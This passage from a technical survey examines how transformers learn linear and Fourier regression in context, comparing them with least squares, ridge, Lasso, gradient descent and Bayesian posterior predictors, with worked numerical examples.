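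On noiseless data with Gaussian weights, the two explanations make the same prediction. The noise experiments favour the prior, because the trained networks shrink their weight estimates by the amount the noise level requires, whereas gradient descent run to convergence would fit the noisy labels as closely as it could. A network could get this effect by stopping gradient descent early, but it would have to learn from the training tasks when to stop. Changing the shape of the weight distribution, for instance so that most weights are zero, is a cleaner test because the minimum-norm solution is then no longer ideal.

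### Shallow and narrow networks

Limited computing capacity can give a transformer a preference that does not come from the task distribution. Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of layers in transformers trained on noiseless data, where the ideal ridge penalty is zero. Networks with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, although even that match was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Enlarging the hidden vectors changed the closest method in a similar way. To resemble ridge regression, networks needed hidden vectors of at least 16 numbers for functions of eight inputs, and at least 32 for functions of 16 inputs.

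So a network with two to four layers shrinks the regression weights more than the training tasks call for. It may have too few layers to finish the calculation, and an incomplete answer can resemble ridge regression even if the network has no preference for simple functions. With a step size of 0.02, gradient descent on the two-input example goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0.3,0.4)$, then $(0.45,0.6)$, then $(0.525,0.7)$. Stopping after a few steps gives weights that are too small, as a ridge penalty would. The resemblance also holds with many examples, because gradient descent converges slowly in the directions along which the inputs vary least, and ridge regression shrinks the weights most in those directions. Akyürek and colleagues did not test whether incomplete calculation explains the shrinkage.

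When pretraining uses a fixed list of weight vectors, ridge regression is not the ideal predictor, and ridge-like predictions can have another origin.

### Algorithms that a transformer could run

A network whose predictions match least squares may compute the solution by a general method, or it may only have learned to give nearly the same answers on prompts like those in training. Several constructions show that a general method is realistic, at least for suitably chosen weights.

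Gradient descent is the easiest method to build. One step from zero gives the weights $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$, so the prediction for a query $x$ is

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x\big)$$

This is a sum of the labels, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, computes sums of this kind. Standard attention first passes the similarities through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Linear attention omits the softmax and can compute the formula exactly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. Trained networks of this type seem to learn this solution. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers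 Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) recounts earlier work in which the trained weights of linear-attention layers closely matched a hand-built version of gradient descent.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with standard attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on one example using a fixed number of layers and hidden vectors whose size grows in proportion to $d$. Adding layers allows the transformer to carry out more steps.

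Newton's method needs far fewer steps. The difficult part of the least-squares formula is inverting the matrix $A=X^\top X$, and Newton's method improves an approximate inverse $M$ by the rule

$$M\leftarrow 2M-MAM$$

With the single example above, the problem is to find $1/25=0.04$. Starting from 0.02, the rule gives 0.03, 0.0375, 0.0398 and 0.039999. Each step squares the relative error, which goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. Gradient descent with step size 0.02 only halves the error at each step, so four steps would reduce it from 1/2 to 1/32. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that trained transformers converge at this faster kind of rate. Predictions were taken after each layer, with the output step retrained each time, so that the layers could be compared with the steps of an algorithm.

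Akyürek and colleagues also built a closed-form method that updates the inverse exactly as each example arrives, using the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for correcting an inverse after a small change to the matrix. The network has to store a $d\times d$ matrix, so its hidden vectors must grow with $d^2$, and every example needs its own group of layers. Their trained networks handled 40 examples with 16 layers, so they cannot have been running this construction literally. They also behaved like ridge regression with hidden vectors much smaller than $d^2$. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives a more efficient construction, which approximates ridge regression to any chosen precision and comes close to the best possible accuracy on noisy linear data with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically.

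All of these are existence proofs, so they don't show what a trained network computes. To investigate that, Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover intermediate quantities from a trained network's activations on functions of four inputs. The probes could recover the vector $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This order is consistent with the network using $X^\top y$ to compute the weights. It doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent and the closed form both use $X^\top y$, and a probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses.

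### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Least squares applies the same rule to every dataset. Multiplying all the labels by ten multiplies its predictions by ten, and it works equally well in every direction of the input space. A network that implemented least squares would have these properties even on prompts unlike any in its training data.

Garg and colleagues drew the test inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space, and the network's error fell to 0.036 after 10 examples, close to what least squares achieves. They also gave all the inputs in a context the same pattern of plus and minus signs but drew the query without this restriction. The error at 40 examples was 0.004, higher than on ordinary prompts but still small. When some directions had much more variance than others, the network's error stayed close to that of least squares for the first 10 examples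 and then stopped falling.

Changes of scale reduced the network's accuracy more. With 40 examples, where least squares makes no error, tripling the weights raised the network's error from 0.0006 to 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. Their problems had 20 equations and five unknowns, so the solution was unambiguous. When they made the regression targets ten times larger, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$. The error of a method that scales its predictions with the targets would have grown a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of about a million unexplained. Gradient descent kept roughly the same precision on the larger targets.

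Liu and colleagues also tested whether extra layers act like extra steps of an algorithm. At first, added depth reduced the error faster than the same number of gradient steps would, as the comparison with Newton's method suggests. But there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers, and the best squared error was about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent reached a value almost a million times smaller. They trace part of the problem to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method require. One layer of standard attention cannot square a number exactly for all inputs, and even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers had a squared error of $10^{-6}$. Linear attention can multiply exactly, and Liu and colleagues used a special procedure to train a three-layer linear-attention network to perform a single gradient step. Repeatedly applying steps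 learned this way reduced the error to about $10^{-13}$. Because the procedure taught the steps explicitly, this result does not show that ordinary in-context training would discover them.

High precision matters for numerical work but has little bearing on simplicity, because an error of $10^{-8}$ cannot change which of several fitting functions a network prefers. The failure on larger targets matters more, because it suggests that how closely the network resembles least squares depends on the scale of the training data.

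Hill and colleagues found the same kind of dependence for input directions. They trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs from one fixed 10-dimensional subspace and tested it on inputs from the 10 orthogonal dimensions. Least squares handles both equally well, but the transformer's error rose sharply on the unfamiliar inputs. When they mixed familiar and unfamiliar components in varying proportions, the error grew gradually with the unfamiliar share. Discarding the unfamiliar components and running least squares on the rest did not reproduce the transformer's errors either.

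This result is compatible with Garg and colleagues' success on low-dimensional inputs, because their network had seen every direction during training. The error of Hill and colleagues' standard network grew quickly as they rescaled the inputs, but here too, training on a wider range of inputs, at three different scales, reduced the problem substantially.

In a second version of the experiment, Hill and colleagues restricted the weights, rather than the inputs, to a subspace and got nearly identical results. Here the failure is evidence against least squares but not against the Bayesian account. Suppose every training function of two inputs has weights of the form $(a,0)$. Given $x=(3,4)$ and $y=5$, the posterior mean predictor has weights $(5/3,0)$. If the true weights are $(0,1.25)$, it will predict 0 with high confidence for the query $(0,1)$, where the correct answer is 1.25. A second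 example would generally rule out every function with weights of the form $(a,0)$, leaving the posterior undefined.

The restricted inputs are more revealing because many procedures, including general least squares, do equally well on the training prompts and differ only on unfamiliar inputs. If training favoured the procedure with the shortest description, least squares would be a strong candidate, yet the network did not learn it. This is weak evidence against such a preference, since a short formula may be hard to express in a transformer's weights.

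The objections are weaker for ambiguous contexts, where a preference can be observed. Hill and colleagues report that the transformer and the regression methods perform similarly on familiar prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The gap becomes large only once the examples determine the answer, when least squares is exact and the transformer is only close.

### Adversarial prompts

Random changes to the prompt may miss differences between two methods that a deliberate search would find. Anwar and colleagues searched for altered examples that force a chosen prediction, which they call hijacking. Least squares is vulnerable to this attack. In the two-input case, changing the label from 5 to 50 changes the minimum-norm weights to $(6,8)$, so the prediction for the query $(1,0)$ goes from 0.6 to 6, and a network that ran least squares would make the same error.

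Anwar and colleagues used functions of 20 inputs with 40 examples, and altered the inputs of a few examples to attack either the transformer or least squares. The two methods disagreed more as the attack's target prediction moved further from the correct answer. Attacks designed for least squares had a similar effect on some transformers but not on others. The disagreement was larger for attacks designed for the transformer, which suggests that the transformer has weaknesses that least squares lacks. Attacks designed for one step of gradient descent disrupted standard transformers but didn't produce the intended predictions, so the transformers were probably not running that method.

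Attacks also failed to transfer between some transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They transferred well between networks with three or six layers, but progressively worse between larger ones. Garg and colleagues had found that larger networks usually do better on unfamiliar prompts. These results suggest that larger networks can agree closely on ordinary data and on many random changes to it while still differing on other inputs.

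Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns only predictions. Two networks could implement the same algorithm with different parameters or numerical errors, and have different weaknesses. An adversarial search looks for the inputs where an approximation is least accurate. The results rule out that these transformers compute exact least squares on every prompt, but they could still compute it approximately.

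### Closed-form solvers found by training

In a much smaller setting, there is some evidence that training can find a closed-form method. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied functions of one input with an intercept, where the least-squares prediction for a query $u$ is

$$\hat y(u)=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is the covariance of inputs and labels. Linear attention can compute all four quantities because they need only multiplication and addition, but dividing by $V$ is difficult.

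Hagiwara's construction uses layer normalisation to divide. This standard component rescales each vector by the spread of its entries. The first of the construction's two layers subtracts the averages from the inputs and labels. The second produces a vector of two large entries, $V$ and $-V$, and two small ones, which are multiples of $C$. The spread of this vector is almost exactly proportional to $V$, so rescaling divides the small entries by $V$ and gives the required ratio $C/V$. The method is approximate and needs many examples because the attention sums also include the query, which has no label yet.

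Hagiwara then trained a transformer with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights and reports that the trained model mainly used this construction instead of gradient steps. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a version with masked attention, which can keep the query out of the sums, and also reports that a trained network used this version.

Both experiments made the closed form easier to find than the usual procedure does. The network was trained to predict the least-squares prediction rather than the label of a new point, and the penalty on the weights favoured solutions with few active connections. The inverse is also simpler with one input, where it is a single division, than with 20 inputs, which require inverting a $20\times20$ matrix.

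## Regression with sparse, sign-valued and low-rank weights

Panwar and colleagues kept the functions linear but changed the distribution of the weights to test whether the preference for small weights comes from the pretraining task distribution or from an algorithm such as gradient descent. A network that always ran gradient descent from zero would still find the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, whereas a preference that comes from the task distribution should change when that distribution does.

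A separate transformer was trained on each of four task distributions, with noiseless labels. Three of the tasks had 20 input variables and 40 examples per prompt. The low-rank task had 100 input variables and 114 examples per prompt, and needed 24 layers instead of 12.

### Four distributions and the norms that suit them

The skewed-covariance task still draws the weights from a normal distribution, but their variances differ by direction, in proportion to $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on down to $1/400$. Among the vectors that fit the examples, the ideal predictor uses the one with the smallest $w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. This norm penalises weight most in the directions where the training weights were small. In the earlier example of $x=(3,4)$ and $y=5$, giving the two weights variances of 1 and 1/4 moves the solution from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(1.15,0.38)$.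 The trained transformer matched the ideal predictor very closely at every context length, both in its errors and in its implied weights.

For the sparse task, Panwar and colleagues drew 20 Gaussian weights and set 17 of them, chosen at random, to zero. The usual estimator here is Lasso, which minimises the squared error on the examples plus a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-input example, Lasso with a very small penalty gives $(0,1.25)$, which has the smallest absolute sum of any vector that fits. In theory, recovering $s$ nonzero weights out of $d$ takes about $2s\ln(d/s)+5s/4$ examples, which is 15 here. The transformer's error curve stayed close to Lasso's. For one function the researchers plotted, the implied weights showed which entries were nonzero once the context held more than 10 examples.

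The sign-valued task sets each weight to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The estimator suited to this task minimises the largest absolute weight, $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$, which gives $(0.71,0.71)$ in the two-input example. It should recover the signs once there are more than $d/2=10$ examples. The transformer's errors again stayed close to the estimator's, and its implied weights began to look like $\pm 1$ after about 10 examples.

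In the low-rank task, the 100 weights are the entries of a $10\times10$ matrix with $W_{ij}=a_ib_j$, where all the $a_i$ and $b_j$ are Gaussian. This matrix has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same row. The estimator minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions, and a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The bound for a $q\times q$ matrix of rank $r$ is $3r(2q-r)$, which is 57 examples here. The transformer had lower errors than nuclear-norm minimisation. Its training used full-sized problems throughout, so a curriculum from easy to hard cannot have caused its preference for low rank.

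On the sparse, sign-valued and low-rank tasks, the transformers also beat ordinary least squares and solved the problem with fewer examples than inputs. A network that always favoured the shortest weight vector could not have done this. The preference can also be for complex functions. A sign-valued function depends on all 20 inputs, so it is as complex as a linear function can be if complexity is measured by the number of relevant inputs.

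### The posterior mean and the most probable function

Lasso is only a stand-in for the ideal predictor on sparse tasks, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose that exactly one of two weights is nonzero, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that its value comes from a standard bell curve. After the example $x=(3,4)$, $y=5$, two functions remain, with weights $(5/3,0)$ and $(0,5/4)$. If only the first weight is nonzero, the label is three times a standard Gaussian number. If only the second is, the label is four times one. With $\varphi$ for the standard Gaussian density, the two probability densities for a label of 5 are

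$$\tfrac13\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac53\right)\approx0.033,\qquad \tfrac14\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac54\right)\approx0.046$$

Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.58. The posterior mean weights are therefore

$$0.42\,\left(\tfrac53,0\right)+0.58\,\left(0,\tfrac54\right)\approx(0.70,\,0.72)$$

The mean weights are both nonzero, although every function in the training distribution has one weight equal to zero. For a new query drawn from a standard Gaussian, the mean weights give an expected squared error of 1.06, compared with 1.83 for the smallest-$L_1$ solution, $(0,1.25)$.

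The mean is also very close to $(0.71,0.71)$, the solution whose largest entry is smallest, so this prompt alone could not show that the network had trained on sparse functions.

In this example, the smallest-$L_1$ solution happens to be the more probable of the two candidates. If the label is 1 instead of 5, the candidates are $(1/3,0)$ and $(0,1/4)$. The first is then more probable, with a posterior probability of 0.57, but the second still has the smaller $L_1$ norm. Lasso finds the most probable weights under a different prior, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero but almost never produces a weight of exactly zero. Lasso therefore differs from the ideal predictor in two ways. It reports the posterior's peak instead of its average, and it assumes a prior that the training tasks did not come from. With Gaussian weights, skewed or not, the posterior's peak and average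 coincide.

The difference usually disappears with more examples. A second example with $x=(1,2)$ and $y=2.5$ rules out $(5/3,0)$, and then the posterior mean, the most probable function and Lasso (with a tiny penalty) all give $(0,1.25)$. Agreement with Lasso on long contexts therefore doesn't establish which of the three the network computes. Panwar and colleagues note that the agreement supports the Bayesian account only if Lasso is close to the posterior mean, and they left checking this to later work.

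### How close the baselines are to the exact answer

With noiseless labels, an exact Bayesian learner needs only four examples to identify the weights on the sparse task. Any three input coordinates can fit three labels perfectly, so after three examples all 1,140 possible choices of three coordinates remain. A fourth example rules out every wrong choice with probability one.

On the sign-valued task, a single example determines the weights. With $x=(3,4)$, the four sign vectors give the labels 7, $-1$, 1 and $-7$, so a label of $-1$ means the weights are $(1,-1)$. The estimator that minimizes the largest absolute entry would instead choose $(-0.14,-0.14)$. When $x$ has 20 Gaussian entries, each of the roughly one million sign vectors gives a different label. A rank-one $10\times10$ matrix has 19 free parameters, and 20 examples generally determine it.

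| Weights | Estimator | Examples the estimator needs | Examples exact Bayes needs | Check against the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed Gaussian | Weighted norm | 20 | 20 | Exact formula |
| Three nonzero of 20 | Lasso | About 15 | 4 | None |
| Plus or minus one | Largest entry | More than 10 | 1 | Sampling, 8 inputs |
| Rank-one matrix | Nuclear norm | 57 | 20 | Sampling, 16 inputs |

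At full size, only the skewed-covariance result quantitatively matches the exact posterior mean. The full-sized sparse and sign-valued results only resemble those of a strong baseline, and the counts in the table suggest that the network falls well short of the ideal. A transformer whose implied weights look like signs only after 10 examples is not computing the exact posterior mean, which would show the signs after one. If its error also follows Lasso's between four and 10 examples on the sparse task, it is not computing the exact mean there either.

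The reason is probably that the computation is too hard. Recovering 20 signs from one label is a version of the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method, and a 12-layer network has no obvious way to search a million candidates in one pass. Limited numerical precision makes this harder, because a network that represents the label only approximately has to treat it as noisy. If so, the training distribution determines what the network prefers, but the network's computing capacity limits how fully it can use that preference.

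Panwar and colleagues approximated the posterior mean by random sampling on smaller problems, with 8 inputs for the sign-valued task and $4\times4$ matrices for the low-rank one. The transformer's errors were close to the sampler's and sometimes slightly lower. No predictor has a lower average error than the exact posterior mean, so the sampler was probably somewhat inaccurate, as the researchers suggest. With 8 inputs there are only 256 sign vectors, so listing them all would have given the exact posterior mean. It can also be computed exactly for the sparse task, since each of the 1,140 choices of inputs has a closed-form Gaussian posterior. In the first version of the paper, Panwar and colleagues concede that in many cases they could not establish conclusively that transformers make Bayesian predictions.

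Listing every possibility soon becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (2025) describes sampling from the posterior under a sparse prior as the "gold standard" for choosing variables, but notoriously hard to carry out, which helps explain why Lasso is so often used instead. *LinearPFN* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison by training a transformer on data from a sparse prior and checking its outputs against the exact posterior wherever enumeration is feasible. However, that network learns to output the probability that each variable matters and the average weights, so its success would not show that a network trained only to predict labels reaches the same posterior.

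*Transformers with Signatures* (2026) constructs a transformer that approximately solves the Lasso problem in context, so a trained network could also match Lasso because it runs a similar algorithm. The low-rank result makes the same kind of explanation less likely for nuclear-norm minimisation, because the transformer beat that method and a faithful copy would not.

### Why implied weights start near zero

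With only a few examples, the implied weights on the sparse, sign-valued and low-rank tasks are close to both zero and the least-squares weights. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. Under each of these priors, a weight vector $w$ and its opposite $-w$ are equally likely, so the mean is exactly zero before the first example. While many candidates still fit the examples, their positive and negative values largely cancel in the average, even if every candidate has large weights.

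The minimum-norm solution is also short at first, but for a different reason. After two examples in 20 dimensions, its squared length is on average only a tenth of the true vector's. Two vectors near zero are near each other, so the early agreement with least squares is very weak evidence of which method the network uses.

For sign-valued weights, the symmetry argument explains why weights stay small after several examples only if the learner cannot make full use of each label's exact value. An exact Bayesian learner would start at zero and then jump to the correct signs after one noiseless example.

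### Weights that break the convexity condition

Panwar and colleagues took the estimators for the sparse, sign-valued and low-rank tasks from a general theory based on convex geometry, published by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in 2012. Sign vectors, for instance, are the corners of a cube. The largest-entry estimator in effect expands a small cube until it touches the set of vectors that fit the examples. This works well when the true weights are at a corner, but it does not favour points inside the cube.

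To test whether transformers have the same limitation, Panwar and colleagues built each weight vector by writing a list of 10 numbers, each $-2$, $-1$, 1 or 2, twice in a row. There are as many of these vectors as sign vectors of length 20, but many lie strictly inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A transformer trained on these vectors performed better on its task than the transformer trained on sign vectors did on its own. The researchers conclude that transformers do not need the convexity condition.

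Bayes' rule has no such condition, so the conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Because the second half of the list repeats the first, each function has only 10 unknowns:

$$w^\top x=\sum_{i=1}^{10}z_i\,(x_i+x_{i+10})$$

Least squares on the ten sums $x_i+x_{i+10}$ would be exact after 10 examples without using the fact that each $z_i$ has only four possible values. So only the errors with fewer than 10 examples can show whether the network uses that fact.

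The same network did worse than the sign-trained one on ordinary Gaussian weights. All of its training vectors lay in a 10-dimensional subspace where the two halves of each vector are equal, so training did not require it to detect a difference between them.

### Training in some directions and testing in others

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) later examined this kind of failure systematically in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. They drew the training weights from a 5-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space and tested on subspaces tilted by an angle $\theta$. For one layer of linear attention and noiseless labels, they proved that the error approaches $r\sin^2\theta$, where $r$ is the dimension of the subspace, and that longer prompts do not remove it. The layer learns to project its estimate onto the training subspace, which removes any part of the weights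 outside that subspace. At 30 degrees the error is 1.25, a quarter of its value at 90 degrees. A six-layer standard transformer, trained on prompts of 150 examples, had the same error when given enough examples.

This departs from the ideal predictor. The training weights also had a variance of $10^{-5}$ in every other direction, so an exact Bayesian learner could recover any weight vector from 20 noiseless examples. Such small components contributed almost nothing to the training loss, which is probably why the networks ignored them.

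Kwon and colleagues then drew each training weight vector from one of two perpendicular subspaces. On long enough prompts, both kinds of network now had errors close to zero at every angle between the subspaces, although the training distribution gave essentially no probability to weights in between.

The sparse two-input prior has the same form, because its weights always lie on one of the two coordinate axes, which are perpendicular. A single linear-attention layer makes predictions that are linear in the labels, so its training loss depends on the regression weights only through their covariance. Under this prior, the variance of the weights is equal in all directions, as it is under a standard Gaussian. The layer therefore cannot learn to favour sparse weights over dense ones, whatever share of its training tasks is sparse. Panwar and colleagues' standard transformers did learn this preference,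 so the architecture limits which preferences a model can learn from its training tasks.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of linear attention when the weights have covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ in training and $C_{\text{test}}$ at test time. One term measures how badly the two covariances are aligned. The paper explains this term using a simpler measure, the average of the diagonal entries of $C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$. If the weights on two inputs have variances 1 and 1/4 in training, this measure is four times as high for test functions that use only the second input as for equally large functions that use only the first.

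Letey and colleagues ran simulations with 120 inputs, whose variances declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. Training on more distinct tasks reduced the error when the test tasks followed the training distribution, but could increase it when the test tasks were poorly aligned with that distribution. The researchers report that their alignment measure also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers, and that training on the test distribution is not always best.

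A network can end up with no preference for the weights it was trained on if those weights cover a wide enough range of directions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used weight vectors of length one for functions of 10 inputs, and trained networks only on vectors within a maximum angle of a fixed vector. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on weights like those in training. Above that, they did about equally well in all directions, including those not seen in training. Noise with variance 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

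A Bayesian predictor with the training distribution as its prior could not do this, since it gives zero probability to weights outside the permitted region. The in-context prior of these networks must therefore be broader than the pretraining task distribution, and Goddard and colleagues leave its form open. Their main test used 50 examples for 10 unknowns, so the data alone determined the answer. Networks trained on angles up to about 90 degrees had lower errors than least squares on shorter contexts drawn from their own training distributions, while those trained on more than 120 degrees performed about as well as it did.

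## Fourier series and the preference for low or high frequencies

The linear functions in the previous experiments differ in the size and pattern of their weights. A function of one number can also be simple by changing slowly, which means it consists mostly of low frequencies. When gradient descent trains a fully connected network on a single function, it tends to reduce the low-frequency part of the error much faster than the high-frequency part. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) calls this tendency spectral bias. Panwar and colleagues tested whether a trained transformer has a similar preference in context.

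### Measuring the frequencies in a prediction

Their functions are Fourier series, sums of waves on the interval from $-L$ to $L$:

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(a_n\cos\frac{n\pi x}{L}+b_n\sin\frac{n\pi x}{L}\Big)$$

A wave of frequency $n$ completes $n$ cycles across the interval. Panwar and colleagues used $L=5$ and $N=10$, which gives 21 coefficients, and drew each coefficient from a standard normal distribution. The function is linear in the coefficients, though not in $x$, so the ideal predictor is again the minimum-norm least-squares fit, with the values of the 21 terms at $x$ as its inputs.

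To find the frequencies in a prediction, the experimenter queries the network at $m$ inputs $x'_j$, as for implied weights, and applies a discrete Fourier transform to the predictions $\hat y_j$. For evenly spaced inputs, this amounts to

$$\hat a_n=\frac{2}{m}\sum_j\hat y_j\cos\frac{n\pi x'_j}{L},\qquad \hat b_n=\frac{2}{m}\sum_j\hat y_j\sin\frac{n\pi x'_j}{L}$$

Each sum picks out one wave because the contributions of the others cancel over the interval. The power at frequency $n$ is $\hat a_n^2+\hat b_n^2$. If a network prefers low frequencies, the power falls as $n$ rises.

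### Ten equally weighted frequencies

The first network trained only on this function class. In one test, the true functions had no frequency above 4. With two examples in the context, the network's predictions had similar power at all ten frequencies. With 21 examples, their power above frequency 4 was close to zero.

The ideal predictor has no preference here either. After a single example $(x_1,y_1)$, the minimum-norm solution multiplies the value of each term at $x_1$ by $y_1/11$, since the squares of the 21 values always add up to 11. The power at every frequency is then

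$$\Big(\frac{y_1}{11}\Big)^2\Big(\cos^2\frac{n\pi x_1}{L}+\sin^2\frac{n\pi x_1}{L}\Big)=\frac{y_1^2}{121}$$

The predicted function is a narrow peak at $x_1$, with ripples around it.

The correct frequencies at 21 examples are not evidence of a preference, because 21 examples determine all 21 coefficients. Contexts with 10 to 20 examples are a better test. A function with highest frequency 4 has only nine coefficients, so if it fits ten or more examples exactly, a learner that favoured low frequencies would choose it, whereas least squares on all ten frequencies generally would not. Panwar and colleagues report that the network's frequencies also resembled those of least squares at the other context lengths they plotted.

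After training, the network had no visible preference for low-frequency functions, even though it had learned them first. Training began with frequency 1 alone and added another frequency every 2,000 steps.

### Mixtures that favour low or high frequencies

The second network was trained on functions whose highest frequency $M$ was drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to 10, with random coefficients for the frequencies up to $M$. It predicted mostly low frequencies on short contexts and recovered the correct ones when it had enough examples. The training order cannot explain this preference, because the training mixture contained all ten values of $M$ from the start.

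The mixture itself favours low frequencies. Frequency $n$ occurs in a share $(11-n)/10$ of the functions. Panwar and colleagues also scaled the outputs so that every class had the same variance. Leaving out the constant term, a function with $M$ frequencies then has on average $1/M$ of its variance at each, so the average power of frequency $n$ is

$$S_n=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{M=n}^{10}\frac{1}{M}$$

| Frequency | Share of functions | Average power $S_n$ | Ideal prediction's power after one example (frequency 1 = 1) |
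|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.293 | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.193 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.085 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Frequency 1 has about 29 times the average power of frequency 10. (Panwar and colleagues list $N$ as the scaling constant for Fourier series, although equal variance requires its square root. Dividing by the highest frequency itself would raise the ratio to about 155.)

The ideal prediction has an even stronger preference for low frequencies. With equal variances, a single label is equally probable under every class, so each class keeps its weight of one tenth. The average of their predictions has amplitude $y_1S_n$ at frequency $n$. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so frequency 1 has about 860 times the power of frequency 10.

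Further examples change the class weights through the marginal likelihood. A function with highest frequency 4 has nine coefficients, which can fit any nine labels but would not fit a tenth by chance, so an exact Bayesian learner would identify the class after ten noiseless examples. The transformer's error was much lower than that of least squares on all ten frequencies when the context had fewer than 20 examples, but higher than that of least squares given the correct $M$. Panwar and colleagues did not compare the transformer with the exact average over the ten classes, although this average has a closed form.

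The third network trained on a reversed mixture with five frequencies. Each function had a lowest frequency between 1 and 5 and included every frequency from there up to 5, so all functions contained frequency 5 but only a fifth contained frequency 1. With the same scaling, frequency 5 has about 11 times the average power of frequency 1. On short contexts, this network strongly preferred frequencies close to 5. The training tasks can therefore reverse the preference for simple functions, at least when complexity is measured by the highest frequency, as in the first version of Panwar and colleagues' paper.

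Training can also produce a preference for few frequencies, whichever they are. In another experiment, each function used three frequencies out of 20, and the network trained on only some of the 1,140 possible sets. When it trained on 100 sets or more, its errors were the same on new sets as on familiar ones. They were also similar to those of Lasso, which favours functions with few nonzero coefficients. An ideal predictor would have done better on the familiar sets, because it would give no probability to the others.

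### Why the reversed mixture was harder to learn

The training data do not fully explain the results. The network learned the reversed mixture much more slowly than the ordinary one, and training failed when Panwar and colleagues extended the reversed mixture to ten frequencies. They suggest that training may be more efficient when the data favour simple functions.

The reversed mixture does not require more examples in the context. A function made of $J$ neighbouring frequencies has $2J$ coefficients, so $2J$ noiseless examples determine it whether the frequencies are low or high. If the network received the values of the waves as its inputs, reversing the mixture would only relabel those inputs, apart from the constant term. The extra difficulty must therefore come from computing high-frequency waves from a single input number.

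One possible cause is a bias in optimisation. Suppose that a network early in training can reproduce only frequencies 1 to 5. These account for 82% of the power in the ordinary ten-frequency mixture but only 18% in the reversed one, so reproducing them reduces the loss far less on the reversed mixture. Theory also links the course of training to how quickly the functions change. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with one attention head trains in one of two regimes, depending on the curvature of the tasks.

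The task may also be harder for any method that starts from $x$. A cosine wave of frequency 10 crosses zero 20 times over the interval, so a polynomial needs degree at least 20 to follow it, compared with 2 at frequency 1. Local averaging also works poorly at frequency 10. With 40 random inputs, neighboring inputs are on average a quarter of a cycle apart, so the labels of the nearest examples are often a poor guide to the query's label.

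A lack of capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first network had the same standard design and learned functions that contained frequency 10, although its training introduced the frequencies gradually. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, construct attention layers that exactly compute features based on polynomials and splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), followed by a layer that approximates least squares. Suitable weights can therefore exist for a wide range of functions, but the construction uses a nonstandard attention function and does not show that gradient descent would find those weights.

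There is also evidence against a fixed optimisation bias towards low frequencies. *Fredformer* (2024) reports that a forecasting transformer learned the low frequencies first when they dominated its data, but learned the high frequencies first when synthetic data gave them the larger amplitudes. The comparison is imperfect because a forecasting network receives the wave's past values directly and does not have to compute the wave from $x$.

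Training probably failed both because the computation is harder and because there was no useful partial solution to improve. Continuing to train the first network on the reversed mixture could separate these causes. If that network learned the mixture, the architecture could represent the solution, and the difficulty would be finding it from a random start. Panwar and colleagues report no such test and give no error figures for the failed run. The failure still limits their conclusion that transformers add no bias of their own, since a task distribution can determine a network's preferences only if the network learns it.

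### Random Fourier features

Fast-changing functions can cause trouble without any mixture of classes. Panwar and colleagues also used waves that depend on several inputs at once:

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}w_i\cos(\omega_i^\top x+\delta_i)$$

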